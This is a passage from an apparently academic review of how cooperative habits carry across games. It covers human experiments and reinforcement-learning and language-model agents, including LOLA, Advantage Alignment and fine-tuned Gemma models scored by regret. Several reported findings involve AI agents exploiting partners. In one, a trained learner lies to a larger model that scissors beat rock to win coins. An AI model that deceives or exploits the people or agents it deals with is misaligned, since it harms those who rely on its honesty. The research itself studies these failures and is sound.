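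Other experiments do find a trait, but in a narrower set of games. *Habits of Virtue*, by Peysakhovich and Rand, cites work by Yamagishi and colleagues (2012) and by Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) in which people who gave more money away in one game also gave more in others. Their giving did not predict how low an offer had to be for them to reject it when someone else divided the money, and in the 2014 study, cooperating did not predict paying to punish selfish strangers. The two sets of findings are compatible. In all the giving games, a person decides how much to give up so that someone else gains, and a prosocial weight would produce similar decisions in all of them. In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, players must also guess what the other player will do, and optimists and pessimists treat that uncertainty in opposite ways.

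### A good precedent with the same partner

*Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* (Camerer and Knez, 2000) tested whether success in a coordination game makes people more cooperative in a later Prisoner's Dilemma. Each student played both games with the same anonymous partner. In the coordination game, a weak-link game, each player chose a number from 1 to 7. If both chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if both chose 1, each earned $0.70, but a player who chose 7 when the partner chose 1 earned only $0.10. The Prisoner's Dilemma used the same seven numbers, with 7 as the most cooperative choice. If both chose 7, each earned $2.10, and if both chose 1, each earned $1.50. If one chose 1 and the other chose 7, the player who chose 1 earned $2.70 and the other earned $0.90. Each game lasted five rounds.

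All 24 players who started with the weak-link game were choosing 7 by its second round. When the Prisoner's Dilemma began, 17 of them (71 percent) chose 7 again. In a control group of 20, who played the Prisoner's Dilemma twice, 3 chose 7 at the start of the first game and 6 at the start of the second. The gap lasted through the fourth round, when 16 of the 24 chose 7, compared with 4 of the 20 in the control group. In the final round, when choices could no longer affect later rounds, only 9 of the 24 and 2 of the 20 still chose 7.

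Judged by joint payoff, this transfer was correct, because a pair earns $4.20 when both choose seven and $3.00 when both choose one. But relying on it was not safe for everyone. The players also guessed their partner's first move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 20 of the 24 expected a seven, which is full cooperation. At least three of those 20 must therefore have chosen a lower number themselves.

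The numbering of the choices seems to have affected whether cooperation carried over. Another 22 students played the same weak-link game and then a Prisoner's Dilemma with three choices, numbered 1 to 3, with the same payoffs as choices 1, 4 and 7 in the longer version. Half began with the most cooperative choice. In the control group for this version, 29 percent did so in their first Prisoner's Dilemma and 42 percent in their second, and the differences were not statistically significant. Camerer and Knez conclude that precedents carry over mainly between games that look alike on the surface.

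The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The three-choice control group came from Caltech and all the other pairs from the University of Chicago, so the comparison mixes two student populations. Among the Chicago students, 17 of 24 cooperated fully when the labels matched and 11 of 22 when they didn't, but chance could produce a difference of that size in groups this small.

In a second experiment with groups of three, 11 of 15 players from groups that had coordinated well began the Prisoner's Dilemma by choosing seven, compared with 4 of 18 from the other groups. Myung (2009), in *Improving Coordination and Cooperation Through Competition*, likewise found more cooperation after better coordination. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the one between pairs because nobody assigned groups to succeed or fail. A group of trusting people might do well in both games without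 learning anything from the first.

### Precedents in a changing crowd

Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, ran a stricter test and found almost no transfer. They put 140 students at the University of Pittsburgh into 14 groups of ten and paired them at random within their group in every round. R was 20, P was 10 and S was 0 throughout. Only T changed, which turned a Stag Hunt (T of 10 or 15) into a Prisoner's Dilemma (T of 25 or 30) or the reverse. Each group played one game for about 30 rounds, switched to the other for about as long, and then switched back. These are the shares of cooperative choices over all rounds of each stage:

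| Order of games | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 30), Stag Hunt (T = 10), Prisoner's Dilemma | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| Stag Hunt (T = 10), Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 30), Stag Hunt | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 25), Stag Hunt (T = 15), Prisoner's Dilemma | 10% | 63% | 12% |
| Stag Hunt (T = 15), Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 25), Stag Hunt | 68% | 5% | 67% |

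Cooperation could have survived in these Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each round had a five-in-six chance of being followed by another, which makes universal cooperation an equilibrium if a single defection sets off defection throughout the group. But experience of cooperation did not help people reach that equilibrium, and people who came from a cooperative game cooperated less at the start than beginners did. In the first round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with T at 30, 60 percent of beginners cooperated, compared with 40 percent of people who had just played a highly cooperative Stag Hunt. With T at 25, the figures were 43 and 28 percent.

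Bad precedents rarely carried over either, with two possible exceptions. One group cooperated in 4 percent of choices in its opening Prisoner's Dilemma and 9 percent in the Stag Hunt that followed. The three other groups that played the same sequence cooperated in 78 to 91 percent of choices in that Stag Hunt. Members of the first group mostly earned 10 points a round when they could have earned 20. However, only one of the ten had cooperated in the first round of the session, so the group may have been wary from the start. The other group failed to coordinate in its opening Stag Hunt, almost always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and then cooperated in 11 percent of choices when it played the Stag Hunt again.

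Both failures happened in the Stag Hunt with T = 15, where hunting hare is risk-dominant because T + P (25) is greater than R + S (20). No group failed with T = 10, where the two sums are equal. A history of defection seems to harm cooperation most when cooperating is already the riskier choice.

Differences in design could explain why Camerer and Knez found a large effect and Duffy and Fehr did not. Camerer and Knez kept the same pairs together, so a player's experience was evidence about the person they would face next, while Duffy and Fehr matched each player with a random member of the group each time. Duffy and Fehr's players also knew both payoff tables in advance and saw one in red and the other in black, which made the change hard to miss, whereas Camerer and Knez told their players nothing about the second game until the first was over.

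No experiment here varied all of these features separately, but one provides evidence on the role of the partner. Cason, Samek and Sheremeta, in *Behavioral Spillovers in Coordination Games*, used a weak-link game, where payoffs depend on the lowest choice in the group, and an easier game where they depend on the median choice. Groups that had coordinated well in the median game did better in the weak-link game afterwards. The effect was weaker, but still present, when group membership changed between games. Players therefore seem to carry over both knowledge about particular people and a more general expectation. Poor coordination in the weak-link game did not worsen later play in the median game.

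The effect of a precedent also fades with time. Peysakhovich and Rand describe two earlier experiments, by Duffy and Ochs (2009) and by Fréchette and Yuksel (2013), in which people moved from repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas that could sustain cooperation to ones that could not. Cooperation dropped sharply at the switch. It was slightly higher in the first decision after the switch than in later ones, and soon settled near zero. Even a brief carry-over could matter more in a coordination game, because the first few rounds can determine which equilibrium a group reaches.

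### Habits carried to strangers

In the first of Peysakhovich and Rand's experiments, 96 people played about 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in one of two environments. In the cooperative one, each pairing had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, and T was 5. In the other, the chance was 1/8 and T was 6, so cooperation could not be an equilibrium. R, S and P were 4, 0 and 1 in both. As intended, people mostly cooperated in the long pairings and mostly defected in the short ones. They then played several one-shot games with people whose earlier play they knew nothing about.

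People from the cooperative environment were more generous. In the Dictator Game, where one player divides 100 points and the other has no say, they gave away 22.7 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for people from the other environment. In the Trust Game, where a player who receives a tripled investment decides how much to return, the cooperative group returned 33.7 percent and the other group 22.1 percent. The researchers adjusted the starting endowments so that the cooperative group was not richer.

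Expectations about the other player's move cannot explain the Dictator Game result, since the recipient makes no move. But people might have given more because they thought the recipient was generous. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans and told them that the recipient had not taken part in the first stage. Giving was again higher after the cooperative environment (27.4 percent, compared with 16.5 percent). The carryover therefore did not depend on a partner's last move or on beliefs about a particular group of players.

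The carryover may have been a habit more than a considered preference. Participants also answered three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. The environment affected the 65 people who got at least one wrong, but had no significant effect on the 31 who got all three right. A second experiment, with 122 people, found the same split in their willingness to pay to punish selfishness. This fits the idea that people who stop to think about a new game carry over less from the old one. But the researchers measured reflectiveness rather than assigning it, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible.

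Whether the generosity was correct depends on whether it is judged by the joint payoff or by the giver's own. In the Dictator Game, giving lowers the giver's payoff and leaves the joint payoff unchanged. In the experiment's Public Goods Game, each point a player contributed produced 1.6 points shared equally among a group of four, so the contributor got back 0.4. Giving there raised the joint payoff but lowered the giver's own, and since the game was played once with strangers, nobody could reciprocate later.

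The design has no neutral group, so we cannot tell whether the long games made people kinder, the short ones made them meaner, or both. Peysakhovich and Rand also list experiments with different results. Bohnet and Huck (2004) found that behaviour in a later one-shot Trust Game did not depend on whether people had earlier played with a fixed partner or with changing strangers. Herz and Taubinsky (2013) found that experience in a very competitive market caused a large and lasting drop in concern for fairness.

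### Two games at once

In daily life people rarely finish one game before starting the next. Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, had 164 students at the University of Michigan play two different games side by side, each with a different partner, for at least 200 rounds. Another 48 played a single game. There were four games, and C and D here stand for the cooperative and selfish actions:

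| Game | Both C | One C, one D | Both D | Best for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 7, 7 | 2, 10 | 4, 4 | Both cooperate |
| Strong Alternation | 7, 7 | 4, 14 | 5, 5 | Take turns defecting |
| Weak Alternation | 7, 7 | 4, 11 | 5, 5 | Take turns defecting |
| Self Interest | 7, 7 | 2, 9 | 10, 10 | Both defect |

The two Alternation games have the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but T + S is larger than 2R, so players who take turns defecting earn more than steady cooperators.

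Playing two games made people worse at the harder ones. Across the Prisoner's Dilemma and the two Alternation games, pairs reached the best pattern in 54 percent of rounds when they played one game and 36 percent when they played two. The largest drop, from 71 to 45 percent, was in Strong Alternation, the only one of the three games where the drop was statistically significant on its own. In the Self Interest game, pairs reached the best pattern in more than 99 percent of rounds whether they played one game or two.

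The mistakes people made in one game depended on which other game they were playing. Mental load could explain a general decline, but it would not predict this pattern. In Weak Alternation, pairs cooperated steadily in 31 percent of rounds when the players were also playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in 11 percent when they were also playing Strong Alternation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defected in 46 percent of rounds when the other game was Self Interest, and in 23 percent when it was Strong Alternation. Each comparison rests on six groups of four people for each combination of games. The difference in Weak Alternation is significant (p = 0.022), but the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma is only suggestive (p = 0.10).

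Bednar and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how widely play spreads over the four cells of the payoff table, to predict which games would influence others. If p is the share of rounds that end in a given cell, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the cells. It is 0 when every round ends in the same cell and 2 when all four are equally common. Among people who played only one game, entropy was 0.02 for Self Interest, 1.68 for both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Strong Alternation, and 1.98 for Weak Alternation. Habits tended to carry over from games with low entropy to games with high entropy.

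Players can lose points by carrying a habit into a game it doesn't suit. In Weak Alternation, steady cooperation earns each player 7 points a round, only half a point less than taking turns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, taking turns earns an average of 6 points, one less than steady cooperation, and mutual defection earns 4, three less. Defection, the habit that suits Self Interest, therefore loses the most points when carried over.

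Carry-over between simultaneous games can also help the players. Bednar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Savikhin and Sheremeta paired a public goods game with a contest where people usually bid too much. Playing both reduced the overbidding and left contributions to the public good unchanged. They also describe an experiment by Cason and Gangadharan in which competing in a market made people less likely to cooperate in providing a public good. The spillover that Cason and colleagues found between their two coordination games disappeared when people played them simultaneously.

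In *Directional behavioral spillover and cognitive load effects in multiple repeated games*, Liu, Bednar and colleagues (2018) staggered the start of two games to see which one influenced the other, since simultaneous play cannot show this directly. Each person played one game with two partners for 100 rounds, then switched to a new game with one partner and kept playing the old game with the other. When the Prisoner's Dilemma was paired with Alternation games, people applied their old strategies to the new game. But people whose old or new game was Self Interest did better than control groups in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Alternation games. In the earlier experiment, Prisoner's Dilemma pairs had reached mutual cooperation less often when they had a second game to play, and had defected most often when that game was Self Interest. Playing an easy game may leave people more attention for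 a hard one, but they may also pick up a habit that is wrong for the hard game. The two experiments give different results on which effect is larger.

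## Reinforcement-learning agents trained to cooperate and then moved

People bring habits from a lifetime of other games to an experiment. A reinforcement-learning agent that starts from random settings has practised only what its designers gave it, so it should provide a cleaner test of transfer. To try another game, researchers can either run the same learning method from scratch in the new game or stop the trained agent's learning and move it there. Only the second method tests transfer, but most papers on cooperative agents report only the first.

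### Why independent learners defect

A reinforcement-learning agent acts on a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it shifts that policy towards actions that have earned more reward. Suppose two such agents begin by choosing at random in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each agent 3 points for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 4 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection. Cooperating earns 1.5 points a round on average and defecting earns 2.5. A random partner doesn't retaliate, so both agents learn to defect. Once both mostly defect, an agent that tries cooperating alone gets 0 instead of 1. Each agent learns as if the other's behaviour were fixed, so it doesn't take into account that its own defection leads the other to defect.

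*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent predicts its opponent's next learning step and calculates how that step depends on its own policy. The agent then changes its policy partly to earn more now and partly to steer the opponent's learning in its own favour. Researchers call this steering opponent shaping. Reciprocity is a good way to steer, because an opponent who faces it learns that cooperating leads to a better score. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each player lost 1 point a round for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, ordinary learners paired with each other lost an average of 1.98 points each per round, while paired LOLA agents lost 1.06. Most of the LOLA agents had learned something close to tit-for-tat.

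LOLA assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting to being shaped itself.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a simpler rule. It uses a quantity called the advantage, which is how much better a round's moves are for a player, counting later consequences, than that player's average prospects in the same situation. Write A for the agent's advantage in the current round and B for its opponent's. An ordinary learner makes an action more likely in proportion to A. Advantage Alignment replaces A with

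A + βγ · S · B,

where S is the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with older rounds counting for less. The number β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is the discount factor, which measures how much the future matters.

If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, S is positive, and the extra term favours actions that help the opponent. If they have gone badly, perhaps because the opponent defected, S is negative, and the term favours actions that hurt the opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent therefore plays much like tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also proved that LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two players' advantages.

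The rule uses only payoffs, so it can be applied to any game. In matching pennies, B is always −A, so the formula becomes (1 − βγS) · A, and after a winning streak the agent reinforces its winning actions less strongly. In defective coordination, the two players' payoffs are equal, so the formula becomes (1 + βγS) · A. This changes how fast the agent learns but doesn't direct it to the better equilibrium. Duque and colleagues proved that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. They present this as an advantage, but it also holds at bad equilibria, so two agents that have settled on C in defective coordination get no push from the extra term to leave.

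### The same method in different games

Foerster and colleagues also trained LOLA agents on repeated matching pennies. In about 99 percent of cases, the LOLA agents learned to play each side half the time, while ordinary learners failed to settle on a strategy. The same method therefore learned the right behaviour in both games, reciprocity in the social dilemma and randomisation in the zero-sum game.

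After training, a LOLA agent's policy in these experiments consisted of five fixed probabilities: one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. None of them depends on the payoffs, so an agent that had learned tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma would go on playing it in matching pennies, where it is easy to exploit.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied a single shaping method to four games. Their method, ShapeLLM, trains a small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, against another copy that learns in the ordinary way. The ordinary learner updates its policy after every 20 rounds. The shaper updates only after five such episodes and sees a running count of all the outcomes so far, so its training rewards it for the way its behaviour changes the other's learning. These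 are the average payoffs per round after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper, ordinary learner | Joint payoff without and with a shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 | 2.00, 4.06 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 | 4.00, 3.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 | 2.60, 7.92 |

In all four games, the shaper's goal was to maximise its own payoff. In the Stag Hunt, the best result for the shaper was also the best for its partner. Nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners had ended up hunting hare, but every pair with a shaper hunted stag. Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agents achieved something similar, but their reward included their partner's payoff. In the other three games, maximising its own payoff led the shaper to exploit its partner.

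Joint payoff is a poor measure of what happened in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The total doubled because one-sided exploitation gives the pair a higher combined payoff than mutual defection, but the partner earned nine tenths less than it would have without a shaper. In Chicken, the total hardly changed because pairs of ordinary learners had also settled on one player swerving and the other going straight. The shaper only ensured that its partner was the one to swerve.

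Garcia Segura and colleagues made the shaper cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma by raising its reward for mutual cooperation above all its other rewards. All pairs then cooperated, and the ordinary learner earned 2.86 a round. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs would have created an equilibrium in which it cooperates and its partner defects, as theory predicts for a prosocial weight of 1.

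The researchers trained a new shaper for each game and tested it with the partner it had trained against. The language model's prompt includes the payoff table, which LOLA's five probabilities don't take as input. A trained shaper might therefore detect a change of game, but nobody tested one in a different game.

### Making language models reciprocate

Unlike the small networks in the LOLA experiments, language models often start out fairly cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this cooperation survives ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three repeated games, and the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model had started with higher payoffs than greedy play produces.

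One of the other games, Trust-and-Split, requires the players to talk. In each round, two players divide ten coins, and each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both simultaneously propose how many coins to keep. They earn the most over time by telling the truth and giving all the coins to the player with the winning hand, since each can expect to have that hand half the time. Models trained in the ordinary way told the truth about their hands but asked for all the coins anyway.

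Piche and colleagues compared these greedy agents with agents trained on the sum of both players' payoffs and with agents trained by Advantage Alignment. All were versions of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. These were their average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Training | With an agent trained the same way | With a greedy agent (own payoff, greedy agent's payoff) |
|---|---|---|
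| Own payoff only | 27.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2, 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of their payoffs cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents could easily exploit them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned a lower joint payoff but were much harder to exploit. They weren't entirely fair, however. When paired with the agents trained on the sum, they earned 44.9 points a round while their partners earned 37.1.

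The researchers also froze some agents and trained a new, selfish learner against each. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model run with low reasoning effort, the learner found ways to cheat, such as sometimes claiming that scissors beat rock. The larger model accepted this and gave up coins. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the learner could not gain by cheating and learned to cooperate. This is good evidence that the finished agent can handle an unfamiliar opponent, at least in the game it trained on.

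The method was less reliable than it appears from the averages. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, and when the researchers tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down into malformed text. They also trained separately for each game, setting β to the smallest value that reliably prevented greedy play in that game (0.5, 1 or 2). A designer would therefore need to know before training which game the agent will play.

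### New partners with other ideas of fairness

A trained agent can also face a new partner in a familiar game. Researchers distinguish self-play, in which agents meet partners they trained with, from cross-play, in which they meet agents trained separately. An agent can do well in self-play only because both partners learned the same arbitrary convention. When Piche and colleagues paired Advantage Alignment agents with each other, they took both from the same training run, so those scores don't show whether separately trained agents would cooperate.

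Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, had already found a kind of game where cross-play breaks down. Imagine that two companies separately train agents to negotiate for them. Each agent has learned to cooperate, but they may have learned different ideas of a fair deal. The simplest example is a lopsided Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Column chooses Bach | Column chooses Stravinsky |
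|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach has the higher joint payoff, 5 against 4, but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, 2 against 1. Tossing a coin that both players can see gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. In the ordinary version of the game, the coin toss satisfies all three standards, so the players have less to disagree about.

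Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA and a method modelled on tit-for-tat, which learns a cooperative policy from a chosen standard of fairness and punishes a partner who departs from that policy. Separately trained agents generally cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game on a grid, but they often failed to cooperate in the lopsided Bach or Stravinsky. LOLA has no explicit standard of fairness, but different training runs settled on different concerts, and agents from those runs then failed to choose the same one.

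The researchers found the same problem in a larger game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins. They can pick up one kind of coin only together, and it benefits one player more than the other. A player can pick up the other kind alone. An agent that dislikes inequality will let the disadvantaged player take some of these extra coins, while an agent that maximises the sum will not. The researchers scored each pair by how close it came to the best possible result under either standard, with 1 as the maximum:

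| First player's standard | Second player: sum | Second player: less inequality | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement about what was fair was disastrous in one direction (0.12) and harmless in the other (0.92). It was probably harmless when each player's standard entitled it to less than the other was willing to give. In the disastrous case, one player took what it considered its fair share, and its partner treated this as defection and punished it. Both agents were trying to be fair, but the retaliation that protects tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma ruined the outcome for them.

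The agents marked "either" could switch standards when they detected that a partner was following a different one. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 if only the first player was flexible, and to 0.69 if only the second was. But flexibility makes an agent exploitable. In the lopsided Bach or Stravinsky, a flexible Column that meets a Row insisting on Bach will choose Bach every time and get 1. If Column insisted on Stravinsky, a sensible Row would eventually switch to it, and each would get 2. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is general, so better training alone would not remove it.

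Later results with language models don't resolve the problem. In the splitting games that Piche and colleagues used, the two players have equal prospects, so different standards of fairness mostly lead to the same outcome.

In the same year, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard test of how agents behave in unfamiliar situations. To an agent, the behaviour of others is part of the environment, so researchers can build new tests by training new partners. Leibo and colleagues created more than 80 test scenarios this way, covering social dilemmas, reciprocity, resource sharing and the division of work. The tests revealed weaknesses in standard learning methods that were not apparent from their training scores. The second version of Melting Pot includes a game in which players ruin a shared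 resource if they harvest too much. Duque and colleagues later applied Advantage Alignment to this game and reported the best results up to then. They trained their agents on that game, so the result is another success for the method but doesn't show that a policy carries over from one game to another.

### Training in many environments

The best evidence that a trained policy can carry over comes from games in which the players' interests don't conflict. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, began with a small grid where two agents earn points by standing on different green squares. An agent that trains with a copy of itself on one fixed grid learns a convention, such as "I go up and you go down", and fails with a partner who has learned the opposite. Training with many different partners teaches an agent to adapt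 to them, but it still fails if the squares move.

Jha and colleagues trained an agent only with itself but moved the squares and the starting positions every time. On a grid it had never seen, with partners from other training runs, it scored 0.93, and perfect play would have scored about 0.96. Training on varied grids had prepared it for new partners as well as new grids.

They then tried the same approach in Overcooked, a video game where two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Agents trained in a single kitchen, using two methods designed to cope with new partners, scored zero in all 100 new kitchens. Jha and colleagues think these agents had learned sequences of moves, such as going to the third cell from the left, without learning the task. Agents trained across a huge range of generated kitchens could work in the new ones. In the five standard kitchens, which their training had left out,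 they also did better with new partners than agents trained in those kitchens.

When the researchers gave a broadly trained agent extra practice in one kitchen, it improved there but got worse in the 100 new ones. More variety didn't always help either. Adding random behaviour to the training partner cut the score in the standard kitchens from 131 to 28 for the same amount of training, probably because the agents needed longer to learn.

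The fixed route of an agent trained in one kitchen is much like a habit of choosing C. Training in varied kitchens makes a fixed route fail while the agent can still correct it. For social dilemmas, the equivalent would be varying the payoff table during training, so that an agent that always chose C would sometimes lose by it. Jha and colleagues did not test this, because their two cooks always share the same reward and neither can gain at the other's expense.

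In an experiment with 80 people, Jha and colleagues' broadly trained agents scored lower than the best agents that had practised in the test kitchens. But they bumped into people less often, and people rated them as more enjoyable partners. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents learned a general norm of getting out of the way by training in many kitchens. This norm helps cooks who share a reward, but in Chicken it would let other players exploit the agents.

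## Language models fine-tuned on the Prisoner's Dilemma and tested in other matrix games

A language model given the payoff table can in principle detect that the game has changed, but it may not do so after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrow task). In the most direct test of this, Tennant and colleagues trained a model on the Prisoner's Dilemma, then changed the payoffs while keeping the prompt format the same.

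### Rewarding a payoff, a norm or a sum

The model was a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Its prompt contained the payoff table, both players' actions in the previous round, and the question of which action would earn the most points. The prompt did not mention the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it used the names "action1" (cooperate) and "action2" (defect) for the actions. The model had to answer with only one of these names, so it could not work through the table in writing.

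Training ran for 1,000 episodes, with five rounds per episode against tit-for-tat or three against another learning copy of the model. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can move the model. These were the four main rewards and what the model learned from each against tit-for-tat:

| Reward | Points for each move | Learned behaviour |
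|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | The model's payoff | Defects nearly always |
| Norm | −3 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | Almost never breaks the norm, and generally prefers to cooperate |
| Joint payoff | The sum of both players' payoffs | Cooperates |
| Own payoff and norm | The model's payoff, minus 3 for breaking the norm | Avoids breaking the norm, and cooperates about half the time overall |

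Models lost 6 points for any answer other than the two names. The researchers also trained some models on their own payoff for 500 episodes and then on the norm or the joint payoff for another 500. These models then played much less selfishly, though they didn't become as cooperative during training as models that had never been selfish.

The selfish model did badly even at maximizing its own score. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 1 point a round after the first, while constant cooperation earns 3. The training probably credited each move only with its immediate payoff, which is always one point higher for defection. If so, the models learned how to respond to the previous round, but the training didn't reward them for planning ahead.

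On the same basis, the combined reward leads to tit-for-tat. If the opponent just cooperated, the penalty reduces the payoffs for defecting from 4 and 1 to 1 and −2, so cooperating is better whatever the opponent does next. If the opponent just defected, there is no penalty and defecting is better. Two tit-for-tat players who start from random previous moves cooperate half the time on average, because some pairs always cooperate, some always defect, and the rest alternate. This matches what the model did.

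Under the norm alone, cooperating and defecting both earn 0 against a defector, so the agent has no incentive to choose one over the other. An agent that cooperates with a tit-for-tat opponent also soon stops facing defection, so it gets little practice responding to it.

### What the regret scores can distinguish

Tennant and colleagues tested the models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and their four other games, with the actions renamed "action3" and "action4". Each model played 50 rounds of each game against an opponent that moved at random, and the researchers averaged the results over five training runs. They scored the models by regret, which is the highest reward available in the game minus the reward the model got. They calculated it separately for the norm and for the joint payoff.

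The model trained on the joint payoff cooperated almost every time, regardless of the game or its opponent's last move. Its regret was lower in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, higher in the other three games, and especially high in defective coordination. An agent that chose C out of habit would produce the same pattern. The table below gives the average joint payoff of two fixed habits against an opponent that tosses a coin, with regret as a percentage of the highest joint payoff in the game.

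| Game | Highest joint payoff | Always C | Always D | Regret of always C | Lowest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 5 | 3 | 17% | 17% |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 31% | 31% |
| Chicken | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 10% | 10% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Defective coordination | 8 | 1 | 4 | 88% | 50% |

In the first four games, no strategy has a higher average joint payoff against this opponent than always choosing C, so the model could have low regret in Chicken without understanding the game. Its higher regret in Bach or Stravinsky isn't evidence of bad play either, because no player can coordinate with an opponent that chooses at random.

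Against this opponent, the habit of choosing C and a concern for the joint payoff lead to different choices only in defective coordination. An agent that cared about the joint payoff would choose D there, but the model kept choosing C, so the reward for the joint payoff had produced the habit. Tennant and colleagues similarly suggest that the model learned to favour cooperation itself because mutual cooperation was the best outcome in training. They also suggest that it may have been unable to take the opponent's previous move into account.

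The regret scores don't include the agent's own payoff. Against a random opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, always cooperating earns 1.5 points a round and always defecting earns 2.5. In Chicken, cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 2. A principal who wanted only points would have preferred the selfish model in both games, at least against an opponent that doesn't respond to the agent's moves.

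### Keeping a norm and playing well

The model trained on the norm had very little regret, measured against that norm, in any of the five games. It almost never defected against an opponent who had just cooperated, and it mostly defected after a defection, so in the tests it behaved much like tit-for-tat. This looks like the study's clearest success, but an agent can obey the norm without looking at the payoffs, because the norm refers only to the actions labelled "cooperate" and "defect".

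In defective coordination, obeying the norm can keep both players at the worse equilibrium. If two agents that never break the norm both start with C, the norm forbids either from ever switching to D, yet their regret as measured by the norm is zero.

Bach or Stravinsky has a similar problem. The fair solution over many rounds is to alternate between the two concerts, but after both players choose C and attend Bach, the norm forbids either of them to choose Stravinsky. In Chicken, the norm allows players to take turns yielding. Whether the norm leads to good play therefore depends on what the labels stand for in each game.

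A high norm score also doesn't show that a model has learned the norm, because an agent that always chooses C never breaks it. The model trained on the joint payoff scored as well as the model trained on the norm itself.

The norm could even lead to a higher joint payoff than the joint-payoff training did. In defective coordination, an agent that copies a random opponent's last move chooses D half the time, which gives an average joint payoff of 2.5 a round, compared with 1 for always choosing C. The copying agent does better only because it sometimes chooses D for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

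### Payoffs, names and positions

If a model has learned to cooperate, it should follow the cooperative action when the action gets a new name or moves to another place in the table. Tennant and colleagues ran several checks of this kind:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| New names, action3 and action4 | Much the same choices |
| Original names with their meanings swapped | The selfish model looked moral, and the cooperative models looked worse |
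| Only the rows or only the columns reversed | Much the same choices for most models |
| Both rows and columns reversed | Selfish models looked more cooperative than those trained on the norm or the joint payoff |
| Payoffs given in sentences | Similar choices |
| A story about cleaning a shared flat, or only the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" | Closer to random, but leaning the way the model had been trained |

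The strongest evidence against a learned concern for payoffs comes from swapping the meanings of the original action names, so that "action2" meant cooperate. The table also listed action2 first. The selfish model had learned to choose action2 and kept choosing it, so its choices looked generous only because the name's meaning had changed.

The success with new action names is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. Action3 meant cooperate and action4 meant defect, so the cooperative action still had the lower number and came first in the table. A model that had learned "choose the lower number" or "choose the first action" would have passed. Names in no particular order would have been a better test.

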